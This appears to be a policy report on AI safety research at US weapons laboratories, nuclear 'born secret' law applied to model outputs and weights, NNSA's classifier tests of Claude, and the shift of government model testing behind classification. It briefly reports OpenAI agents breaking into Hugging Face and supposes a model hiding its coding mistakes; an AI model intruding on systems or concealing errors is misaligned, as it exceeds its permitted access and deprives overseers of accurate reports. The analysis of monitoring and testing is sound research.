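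Livermore separates classified and unclassified computing by buying machines in pairs. El Capitan does classified work, and its unclassified companion, Tuolumne, has a peak speed of 294 petaflops (million billion calculations per second), about a tenth of El Capitan's. In the previous pair, the unclassified machine, Lassen, had a peak of about 23 petaflops, nearly a fifth of the roughly 125 petaflops of its classified counterpart, Sierra. Tuolumne is more than twelve times as fast as Lassen, but unclassified users now have a much smaller machine relative to their classified colleagues than they did before.

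Tuolumne, about a tenth the size of El Capitan, is large enough for interpretability research. It has about 1,150 nodes, each with four processors and 512 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a thousand gigabytes, so four nodes would hold it and leave room to record its internal activity. Sixteen copies running at once would need 64 nodes, or less than 6% of the machine. The imagined scientist could do her work with a share of Tuolumne, provided she can count on it for three years.

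Los Alamos's experience suggests that this cannot be taken for granted. The laboratory opened Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processor chips, in April 2024. In its first year scientists used it for unclassified work on materials, disease and the electric grid. At the end of January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado and move the machine to a classified network, where researchers from all three weapons laboratories would share it. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model and described the move as already complete, which places it earlier in 2025 than some accounts suggest.

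Los Alamos National Laboratory says it had always planned to move Venado. Mark Chadwick, who oversees simulation and computing there, repeated this in the laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), but added that the move "happened quickly because of the incredible pace of innovation in AI". If so, Los Alamos had only ever meant Venado to serve open science temporarily, but it ended that period sooner because the machine had become more valuable for AI. That value would also make a safety group want to use Venado.

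Los Alamos has not published an account of where Venado's open projects went. Some could have moved to Chicoma, a smaller unclassified machine at the laboratory, and others may have finished or continued with cleared staff. In August 2025 the laboratory said it planned another AI machine for basic research in 2026. Vision, one of the two Los Alamos computers in NNSA's July 2026 announcement, is meant for unclassified science but was still only planned at that point. Open users therefore lost their best machine at least a year before its replacement. Los Alamos listed "effective guardrails against biological threats" among the subjects for the classified Venado, so some AI safety research probably moved to the classified system along with the plutonium studies.

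### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump established by executive order in November 2025, could change these proportions because it is supposed to serve the whole Department of Energy. Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) reports that the mission aims to double the productivity of American research within ten years by joining the department's supercomputers, laboratories, data and AI systems into one platform.

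The order provided no money, and the funding comes from several sources. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million for the first shared models, data systems and automated laboratories. On the weapons side, the Department of Energy's *National Nuclear Security Administration FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) included $146 million for 2026 "to accelerate AI for Nuclear Security" before the mission was named. For 2027 the administration wants the Office of Science to give priority to AI while the office's total budget falls by $1.1 billion, or 13%. Any resulting harm to other civilian science would come from lost funding rather than from research bending toward national-security missions.

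In February 2026 the department published the problems it wants the mission to solve. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* lists 26. They divide roughly as follows, though a few could fit in more than one group:

| Main purpose | Challenges | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, industry and infrastructure | 9 | Fusion power, the electric grid, critical minerals |
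| Science and general technology | 8 | Quantum computing, particle physics, biotechnology |
| Nuclear weapons and nuclear security | 8 | Weapons production, tracing smuggled nuclear material |
| Cleaning up nuclear sites | 1 | Treating radioactive tank waste |

So fewer than a third belong to NNSA. On paper, the mission covers a wider range of work than any weapons laboratory's budget, and it might help a scientist at Los Alamos find civilian partners more easily than before.

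None of the 26 challenges is about AI safety. Several include things that safety researchers work on, but as parts of a tool. The fission-power challenge calls for explainable AI, and one on materials calls for systems that are "interpretable" and "trustworthy". In another, language models would write safety analyses for hazardous nuclear facilities, with test procedures to check their output. The challenge on nuclear emergencies has the strictest requirements. Its system would combine radiation readings, simulations and intelligence reports to advise officials during a crisis, and the challenge requires rigorous red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and a human to approve decisions.

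The same challenge lists embedding AI "into critical decision loops" as one of its benefits. A researcher could use Genesis money to measure how often the system gives bad advice, but she would have more trouble getting funding to study whether officials make worse decisions with it, because the challenge's premise is that they make better ones. The department may still fund safety research elsewhere, but a scientist who wants Genesis money has to present safety as a way to deliver something else.

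### Did military money redirect physics?

Historians have argued since the 1980s about whether military funding changes a science or only expands it. Paul Forman argued in *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987), a study of American physics from 1940 to 1960, that it changed the character of the field as well as its size. In the 1950s nearly all the significant money for academic physics came from the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission, whose work was then mainly military. In Forman's account, physicists turned towards techniques and devices, and towards problems whose solutions gave control over nature more than understanding of it. He argued that they were mistaken in believing they chose this work freely.

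Forman's central example is the research that led to the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser. Charles Townes had worked on radar during the war and afterwards studied how molecules absorb microwaves, in a Columbia University laboratory that the armed services funded. The services wanted sources of shorter radio waves, and Townes worked out the idea for the maser in 1951 while in Washington for a meeting of a Navy committee on such sources. No officer had told him to invent it, and much good physics followed, but Forman argued that the sponsor's needs had determined which good problems physicists found interesting.

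Daniel Kevles replied in *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990) that one can't say military money diverted physics without knowing the course it would otherwise have taken, and that there is no true physics apart from what physicists do. He also argued that influence ran both ways, because physicists helped decide what national security required. The same agencies also paid for much fundamental work, including particle accelerators that had little to do with weapons.

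Kevles's objection is strong against any claim that physics went wrong, but weaker against the claim that funding moved it in a particular direction. Even someone who doubts that a correct list of questions exists can ask which questions had more people working on them because the Navy was paying. The objection is also less of a problem for AI safety than for physics, because safety research has a purpose outside itself. If a programme exists to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, people can judge whether its questions serve that purpose without a theory of what computer science ought to be.

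In *Science on a Mission* (2021), Naomi Oreskes studied Scripps, Woods Hole and Lamont, three American centres of oceanography that relied heavily on the Navy during the Cold War. The Navy needed to know how sound travels through water and what the sea floor looks like, because it had to hide its own submarines and find Soviet ones. Scientists learned a great deal about how sound and submarines move through the ocean, but much less about what lives there. The Navy also classified detailed depth measurements, which Oreskes argues delayed the debate over how continents move.

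Her evidence partly answers Kevles, because she can compare subjects within one science. Marine biologists worked in the same period as the acoustics experts, and sometimes at the same institutions, so the difference in what each group learned is a guide to the sponsor's influence, though a rough one, since ocean life might have been harder to study or less fashionable anyway. A well-known case supports the other side. The Navy paid for *Alvin*, a small research submarine, and in 1977 scientists diving in it found hot springs on the Pacific floor surrounded by animals that nobody had expected. Without the Navy's money, biologists might have found them much later.

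### Telling redirection from growth

New funding can expand AI safety research as a whole while drawing researchers away from a particular subject, so total spending is weak evidence of what happened to that subject. Suppose 20 researchers in the country study whether AI models deceive their overseers, and a weapons laboratory hires 60 people for a new programme on reliable AI. If all 60 were previously physicists and engineers, the country keeps its 20 deception researchers and gains 60 people working on reliability. If ten of the 60 came from the original 20 and changed subject, the wider field still grows from 20 people to 70, but the number studying deception falls by half. A report that gave only the laboratory's headcount would be the same in both cases.

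The first thing to find out is where the staff came from and what they worked on before. Publications would show most of this. Losing ten people could matter a good deal in a field as small as AI safety, at least for some years. Physics in the 1950s had more time to adjust because military money also paid to train a new generation. A weapons laboratory that trained many new interpretability researchers could also make up for those it hired away, if some of the new researchers later left for other subjects.

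Rejected and altered proposals would be even better evidence, but the laboratories rarely release them. They could keep the first draft of each LDRD proposal alongside the funded version and let an outside panel read both in confidence. The panel could then see whether reviewers regularly moved projects from public dangers towards weapons applications. If the first drafts already favoured weapons applications, scientists might be adjusting their own proposals before submitting them, or the laboratory might simply attract people who like weapons problems. Interviews with recent recruits could help distinguish these explanations.

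Another test is whether researchers change their questions when Congress adds or removes money for a reason unrelated to AI. One such change came in the 1990s, when the laboratories tried to find civilian work. If researchers drop a subject as soon as weapons money arrives and return to it when that money goes, the sponsor was probably directing them. Kevles's picture fits better if they keep the subject throughout and only run larger experiments when they have more money.

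The evidence from Livermore and Los Alamos is still too thin to tell whether AI safety research would grow or be redirected. Livermore's Tuolumne supercomputer is a case of growth, because open users got a far faster machine even though their share declined. Los Alamos's Venado is closer to redirection, because the same processors switched from serving one group of users to serving another.

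## When does a finding about AI become a nuclear secret?

When Los Alamos moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network, it restricted access to everything on the machine, whatever the subject. Nuclear weapons law instead applies to the information itself, wherever it is stored, including on a student's laptop. A safety researcher who gets a public chatbot to explain part of a weapon's design could therefore possess a state secret, even if no official has ever seen it.

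### What the law makes secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data the government has released from the category. Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that anything that fits the definition is secret from the moment it exists, without an official having to decide that it is. This doctrine is known as "born secret" or "born classified".

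Most other government secrets depend on an executive order. The comparison below uses Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009.

| | Ordinary classification | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An order that a president can replace | An act of Congress |
| When the secrecy begins | When an authorised official decides on it | When the information comes into existence |
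| Whose information | The government must own, produce or control it | Anyone's |
| When the secrecy ends | On a set date or event, and for most historical records after 25 years | Only when the government decides to release it |

The Act requires the Department of Energy to keep reviewing Restricted Data and to release what it can without undue risk to national security. It can release a whole subject at once, as it did with much of laser fusion in the 1990s. If the information mainly concerns the military use of weapons, the Department of Defense must agree to the release. The two departments can also move such information into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name.

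Quist's history contains a good argument for being this strict. In 1940, before the United States entered the war, American physicists agreed among themselves to hold back papers on nuclear fission. One of these papers reported a basic physics measurement that German scientists had got wrong, and Germany took a much more difficult approach to building a reactor as a result. Without the agreement, the American physicists could easily have published the correct measurement.

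Congress later tried to separate basic science from weapons technology in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The first draft left basic nuclear research free and restricted only the related technical information, but legislators found the line too hard to draw, and the final Act controlled both. AI research has a similar problem, since a general method for reading the information stored in a model is basic science until someone uses it on a model that contains weapons information.

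The Act is stricter for laboratory staff than for outsiders. It punishes outsiders for passing on Restricted Data only if they intend to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or have reason to believe the data will be used that way. Employees of government contractors, who include nearly everyone at the weapons laboratories, commit an offence if they knowingly give the data to an unauthorised person. The fine is small, but losing a clearance can end a career. A Livermore scientist therefore has more reason than a professor to keep quiet about a finding that might be Restricted Data.

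### The magazine that had the secret

The main court case on the born-secret doctrine concerned a magazine article. Howard Morland, a writer with no security clearance, had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees to piece together how a hydrogen bomb works. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, prepared to publish his article. The department told the editors that it contained Restricted Data and went to court when they refused to remove the material.

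According to *AI “Born Secret”?*, by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, the government accepted that the underlying science was publicly available but said that the danger lay in presenting certain concepts together for the first time. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March 1979, writing that a mistaken ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

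The secret came out while the magazine was appealing the injunction. An investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union found weapons reports mistakenly left on open library shelves at Los Alamos. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, wrote a letter to a senator about the same subject, and a Madison newspaper printed it on 16 September. The government moved to drop its case the next day, because an injunction could no longer keep the idea secret. *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November.

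The appeals court had heard the arguments only days earlier and never ruled on them. No higher court has since decided whether the government can stop private citizens from publishing nuclear ideas they worked out on their own. A preliminary injunction is provisional, and a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts.

Either side could win a new case. American courts very rarely let the government block a publication in advance, and in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. People also have poor warning of what is forbidden if a law makes their own thoughts secret without any official telling them. But Congress had passed no law authorising an injunction against the Pentagon Papers, whereas the Atomic Energy Act provides for one. A judge facing a real weapons design might well block publication, as Warren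 did.

### Outputs and intent

The statute most clearly covers a model's output. If a chatbot prints a design fact that the department has not released, the text meets the definition of Restricted Data whether the model memorised the fact or worked it out from public physics. Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that a court would find liability even for an answer assembled from public sources.

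That may be too confident about criminal punishment. A conviction under the Act requires a person who communicated the data with a certain intent or belief, and an AI company's staff may be unable to tell that an answer is correct. An injunction would be easier to get, since the Attorney General can seek one against anyone about to break the law.

Zhang and Henderson also point out that Warren treated the magazine's "reason to believe" as more or less established once the government had shown that the information could cause injury. They suggest that, by the same reasoning, a company's published warnings about nuclear risk could count against it. They quote an October 2024 statement in which Anthropic said it was substantially closer to such risks than a year before.

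This would be a perverse result for safety, because a developer that never tested its models would have no warnings on file. But the comparison with *The Progressive* is imperfect, because the department had told its editors that this particular article contained Restricted Data. A company that says models in general are becoming more dangerous has received no such notice about any particular answer.

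### Are the weights secret too?

Zhang and Henderson suggest that an open model, whose weights anyone can download, might be born secret if the public could retrieve nuclear secrets from those weights. Users reach a closed model only through the company's service, and the company can filter the answers, so perhaps only the outputs would be secret.

The distinction makes practical sense, because nobody can recall a downloaded model, but it fits the Act's definition less well. The Act defines Restricted Data by what the data concern and does not mention how easily someone can get them. A weapons drawing locked in a safe is still Restricted Data. Similarly, if a model's weights contain a nuclear secret, filtering the model's answers does not remove it. The filter matters to a later question, whether the company has communicated the secret to anybody. Zhang and Henderson themselves call current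 safeguards fairly porous, and a thief who copied the weights could run them without the filter.

It is also unclear what it means for weights to contain a secret. If a model has memorised a leaked document, its weights resemble a badly organised copy of it. But a model might instead have learned enough ordinary physics to work out the answer when someone asks. Zhang and Henderson mention John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper in 1976 from public information. They say that the government classified his paper, but nobody suggested that his physics education was Restricted Data. By that analogy, a model that works out a design would produce a secret output from weights that are not secret.

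Zhang and Henderson raise the possibility that only the weights attributable to the nuclear information would be secret. Livermore's work on image models gives some reason to doubt that anyone could separate those weights from the rest, since its autoencoder did not reliably isolate even everyday ideas. No court has ruled on any of this, for open or closed models.

### Questions, scores and interpretability results

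Test questions about weapons are at greater risk of being classified than they may seem, because a long list of good questions shows a reader which facts about weapons matter. The answer key is at even greater risk. The risk is much lower for questions a researcher writes from textbooks than for those a weapons designer writes from experience.

A score can confirm design data even though it contains none. If a laboratory published its questions and reported that a public model had answered number 14 correctly, anyone could ask the model that question and get an answer the government had in effect confirmed. For this reason, the Department of Energy has long told people with clearances not to confirm or deny classified information that appears in public. An overall percentage on a hidden set of questions reveals much less. Officials might still classify it under the executive order, as a fact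 about the government's testing, even if it isn't Restricted Data.

Whether an interpretability finding counts as a nuclear secret depends on its content. A paper on locating the pattern a model uses to recognise dangerous requests contains nothing about weapons, but one that included an unreleased design fact extracted from the model's middle layers would contain Restricted Data. So would a pattern's label if it stated the fact. The case is harder if researchers publish a way to switch off a model's refusals and show that it works on nuclear questions, without printing the answers. The statute covers data "concerning" weapons design, and a prosecutor could argue that the word is broad enough to include the method, but a court seems more likely to say the method concerns the model.

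The doctrine may also affect who can demand that AI models be tested for nuclear risks. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act could override state laws on nuclear information from AI, including parts of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. If they are right, a state could not easily require its own tests when federal officials choose not to disclose theirs.

### What came out of the tests of Claude

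The best-known attempt to do safety work under these rules is NNSA's partnership with Anthropic, which began in February 2024. Testing started that April. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, NNSA's experts tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a top-secret computing environment. Anthropic believed that no frontier model had been used in such an environment before, and it did not disclose the findings.

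In August 2025 the partners announced a classifier that could be shared outside the classified work. It is a separate AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones, and Anthropic compares it to an email spam filter. NNSA could not share its classified knowledge about weapons, and Anthropic could not share its users' private conversations, so they used synthetic data, meaning conversations invented for the test.

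NNSA first wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish weapons work from questions about energy, medicine or policy, and kept its secrecy level low enough for Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic built the classifier from the list. It then used examples from NNSA to generate several hundred artificial prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the process. The result could be published openly because the prompts did not expose any users or, presumably, any weapons secrets.

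The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Anthropic does not state what share of the prompts were harmful, but these figures imply that it was about 73%. The only errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of the whole test, and 3.8 divided by 5.2 is about 0.73. CDO Magazine puts the total at 300 prompts, which would mean that roughly 220 were harmful, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and only about 80 were harmless.

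Eighty harmless conversations are too few to show that the classifier raises no false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged nearly 4% of harmless conversations would still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing that test without an error. Real traffic also contains far more students than bomb-makers. If a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate screened 100,000 innocent nuclear conversations and ten dangerous ones, it would flag about 1,000 of the innocent conversations and nine or ten of the dangerous ones. About 99% of its alarms would be wrong, even though it had classified 99% of the conversations correctly.

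Anthropic did find false alarms in use, when the classifier flagged people who were only discussing news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled these conversations harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. That is better evidence than the synthetic test, though testers who use deliberately alarming prompts may be easier to catch than a patient spy.

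Outsiders can check the arithmetic but little else. They cannot see the warning signs, the prompts or the conversations that the classifier missed. At launch the classifier monitored only a share of Claude's traffic, so an outside tester couldn't tell whether it had examined a given conversation. NNSA supplied the list of warning signs and also judged the test. The high score therefore shows that Anthropic followed the list well, but it is weak evidence about dangers that the list leaves out.

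The results for Claude itself are even more secret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, says the company does not test the model for nuclear risks itself and does not publish NNSA's results. NNSA gives it only "high-level metrics and guidance", so the people who decide whether to release the model do not see the detailed evidence either.

### Was there anything to protect?

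Heidy Khlaaf, a nuclear safety specialist who is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks the exercise may have accomplished nothing. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan* reports that she called Anthropic's promise both a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data. If Claude never saw nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier protects nothing.

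Anthropic had presented the work as preparation for more capable models, and it answered the criticism by saying that it builds such safeguards ahead of the risk. That policy is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the first tests found anything.

Khlaaf's premise is the weaker part of her argument. Morland had no secret documents and still worked out enough to alarm the government. A model that can reason may combine public facts as he did, and Zhang and Henderson single out AI systems that do research on their own as a way someone could reconstruct nuclear secrets. Tests in neighbouring fields give mixed evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes a crop disease exercise in which all the teams used the model, and two of the three teams of general biologists did better than all three teams with specialists. But experts who tested it on chemical weapons found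 it had trouble going beyond the published literature without special prompting.

Her stronger point is that if the experts failed to get secrets out of Claude, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may have had no secrets to reveal. Publishing the results might settle which explanation is right, but it could also show readers which models might reveal secrets.

### After the quarrel with the Pentagon

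The tests survived the change of administration in January 2025, but it is less clear that they survived 2026. On 27 February, President Trump said that the government would stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) attributes this to Anthropic's refusal to lift all its limits on military use. The company objected to mass surveillance of Americans and to weapons that fire without human involvement.

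The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk within a week, as O'Brien and Toropin reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). On that reading, it would hardly affect NNSA, which is part of the Department of Energy. But the president had instructed all federal agencies to phase out the technology within six months. In Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026), an NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology.

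Neither side appears to have announced what that review meant for the nuclear tests. By June, Trump was saying that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, though *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warned that the calm might be temporary. Anthropic's documents don't show the outcome either. The June system card for Mythos 5 has sections on chemical and biological tests but none on nuclear ones. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological risks.

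The dates do not fit well with the idea that the dispute ended the nuclear work. Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February, three days before the blacklisting, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes chemical and biological thresholds in that version too. The company was still interested in the subject in July, when it was recruiting analysts to work on nuclear, chemical and biological harm, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (2026). The new staff might work alongside NNSA or replace part of what it did.

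If the tests did stop, political pressure would be a better explanation than a shift in the labs' research toward national-security missions. The quarrel was about what the military could do with Claude, and there is no sign that NNSA found the tests unwelcome. Secrecy still made the damage harder to see, because nobody had published the results of the earlier tests, so the public would not notice if the tests stopped.

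### Which safety research is exposed

The Opus 4.6 system card gives pages of biological results, with scores and descriptions of the tests, but only one paragraph on nuclear risk, with no numbers. The company and model are the same in both cases, but the comparison is rough because Anthropic did much of the biological testing itself, which explains part of the difference. Still, no statute makes biological knowledge secret from the moment it is created, so a company can test for it and publish the results without first asking the government what it is allowed to know.

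| Safety research | Exposure to the doctrine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing what a model knows about weapons design | High | Questions, answers and detailed scores can all reveal or confirm secrets |
| Finding or erasing weapons knowledge inside a model | High with real facts, low with harmless substitutes | The method is general, but the example may be secret |
| Detecting dangerous nuclear conversations | Moderate | Overall accuracy can be public, while the warning signs stay hidden |
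| Getting round a model's refusals | Usually low | The technique contains no weapons data, though a transcript might |
| Deception, tampering with tests, monitoring and general interpretability | Very low | The findings concern the model's behaviour |

Moving research that could fall under the born-secret doctrine to a university would not make it public, because the doctrine applies there too. For most work on deception or monitoring, a laboratory has no good reason under the Atomic Energy Act to publish less than a university would.

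The exception is general research that uses weapons information. Suppose a Livermore team wants to know whether a model hides its mistakes when it writes code. If the team uses a public model and ordinary programming tasks, the law does not restrict the result. If it uses weapons codes because its colleagues care about them, the transcripts will probably contain Restricted Data, and a reviewer will have to approve even a bland summary. Outsiders could read, for example, that the model hid 8% of its mistakes, but they could not repeat the experiment.

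The approach behind the nuclear classifier would help here. The team could run the same experiment twice, once on the weapons codes and once on invented tasks of similar difficulty, and publish the second version in full. If the two gave similar results, a reviewer might also let the team say so. The second experiment would take extra time and money, and a programme office interested only in its weapons codes would have little reason to pay for it.

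## Is government testing of AI models moving behind classification?

The secrecy around NNSA's tests of Claude comes largely from a law about nuclear weapons. No comparable law covers a model's ability to break into computers, but in June 2026 President Trump ordered a classified process for measuring it. A week later, news reports said his officials had told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to stop publishing its reviews of models.

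Nearly all of this has happened at the National Security Agency (NSA), the Commerce Department and the White House, not at Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia. It is evidence of a trend in government, not of how the weapons laboratories behave. The trend would still affect a safety group at one of the laboratories, because the agencies that wanted its results could also decide who else read them.

### What Executive Order 14409 does

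To measure a model's cyber abilities, testers typically give it a practice network with known weaknesses and record how far it gets without help. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way of measuring these abilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, the military intelligence agency that breaks into foreign computer systems and protects American ones, makes the final decision. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through its standards agency, NIST, which houses the AI testing centre.

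A company can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the company can let officials examine the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. The order expressly does not require a licence, so a company may decline and release the model anyway.

Companies may not feel so free in practice. That same month, the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which effectively took them off the market until the company strengthened their security (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

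Suppose the NSA's director secretly sets the threshold at 40 tasks out of 100. A developer whose model solves 55 of the 100 tasks in a public cyber test can't tell whether it meets the threshold, because the secret tasks may be harder. If the director later raises the threshold to 60 and fewer models qualify, outsiders won't know whether the models became safer or the standard became looser.

The order is also narrow, because its tests cover only cyber abilities and leave out biological weapons, deception and models that escape human control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as part of an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks. The White House narrowed the subject without a weapons laboratory, though a laboratory might well narrow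 it in the same way.

### What officials finished in August

The order gave the agencies 60 days. On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework, the rules for participating companies, had been complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The statement did not cover the classified benchmark, which had the same deadline.

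Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework. The next day officials presented the framework to a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, but nobody could scan or photograph it. A month later companies were working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an article on how the framework treats incidents.

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended such briefings. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026) cites them as saying that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either. Officials from several agencies review each model, which stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. The framework excludes open models, which developers cannot withdraw after release. It also has no procedure for companies to report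 publicly on harm done by models they have not yet released, although OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

Classification does not explain this silence, because the order does not classify the framework. The order does make the benchmarking process classified, and Axios reports that the threshold is classified too. The White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". So part of the testing regime is moving behind classification, while another part is unclassified but unpublished. The second kind of secrecy may be harder to end, because ordinary classification expires at a set point and officials can withhold an unclassified document indefinitely, though a journalist can request it under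 the Freedom of Information Act.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. A year later the institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published reports on both. Sandia and Livermore ran their pilot on biological knowledge for the US institute.

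In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and serve as industry's main contact in government, according to NIST (2025). The office is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name probably follows from an order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order as replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the president prefers.

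The US center for AI safety has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. NNSA requested nearly fifteen times as much for 2026 for AI in nuclear security alone.

The centre also lacks a permanent head. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a description of the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director has filled in since. Removing someone because of a former employer would be political pressure at any agency,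 and it does not show that a security mission is driving the change.

The instruction to stop publishing looks more like a security decision. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a pause in public reports while officials carried out the June order. It relays a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. If that account is right, a security programme changed what a civilian office could publish, which fits this report's definition of bending. But the office is not a weapons laboratory, and the programme concerns computers rather than warheads.

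### How much did the centre stop publishing?

The Associated Press was too broad in November when it described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. NIST lists several later items from the centre, including practices for handling incidents while training and testing models, and assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models released in June and August. The centre and the British institute also tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, in July and published a preliminary assessment.

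On 24 November the centre invited comments, until 22 February 2027, on draft guidance for measuring uplift, which the Los Alamos biology experiment tried to measure. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Outside researchers can therefore still see and criticise some of the centre's methods.

Outsiders mostly cannot see how American models perform. NIST's list appears to contain no assessment of a named American model since the joint tests of 2024, so this gap may have opened well before the June instruction. The work on Chinese models may also have narrowed. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cited reports that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in those models, although the administration had directed it to study both in its own AI plan.

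This selection could mislead people who rely on the reports. A business that reads several official accounts of security flaws in Chinese models, and none about American ones, might conclude that the American models are safer. That may be true, but readers can't tell from the reports unless the centre publishes results from the same tests for both.

Formally, the centre still has a role alongside the NSA. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the lead on "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. However, an unclassified evaluation need not be public, and the voluntary agreements with companies can keep results confidential.

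### Reporting to the White House

The centre's line of command has also become less clear. Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an account from the news site The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier.

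Supporters of the arrangement argue that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That is a serious argument for an office with $10 million and no permanent director. A technically excellent report has little effect if nobody with authority reads it, and Cairncross has a formal role in deciding which models the June order covers.

Critics fear that officials could alter or soften findings to suit the technology industry. They cite no known case, but one would be hard to detect if the findings were unpublished. Their worry is also about politics and business, so it would apply even if the NSA had no part in testing. A safety group at Livermore could face the same pressure through the energy secretary, who, like the commerce secretary, serves at the president's pleasure.

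### Plans to test models at the Department of Energy

Classified testing predates Trump's order. In October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI that told the NSA to develop classified tests of cyber abilities. It also told the Department of Energy, working mainly through NNSA, to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks and to be able to run both classified and unclassified ones. But the memorandum made the safety institute, a civilian office, the companies' main point of contact for voluntary tests, whereas Trump's order gives the NSA's director the central decision.

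It is unclear whether the memorandum is still in force. The list of actions Trump cancelled on his first day back in office included Biden's main executive order on AI but not the memorandum. In June 2026 Trump issued his own memorandum, NSPM-11, which the Congressional Research Service describes as guidance for speeding up the use of AI in national security.

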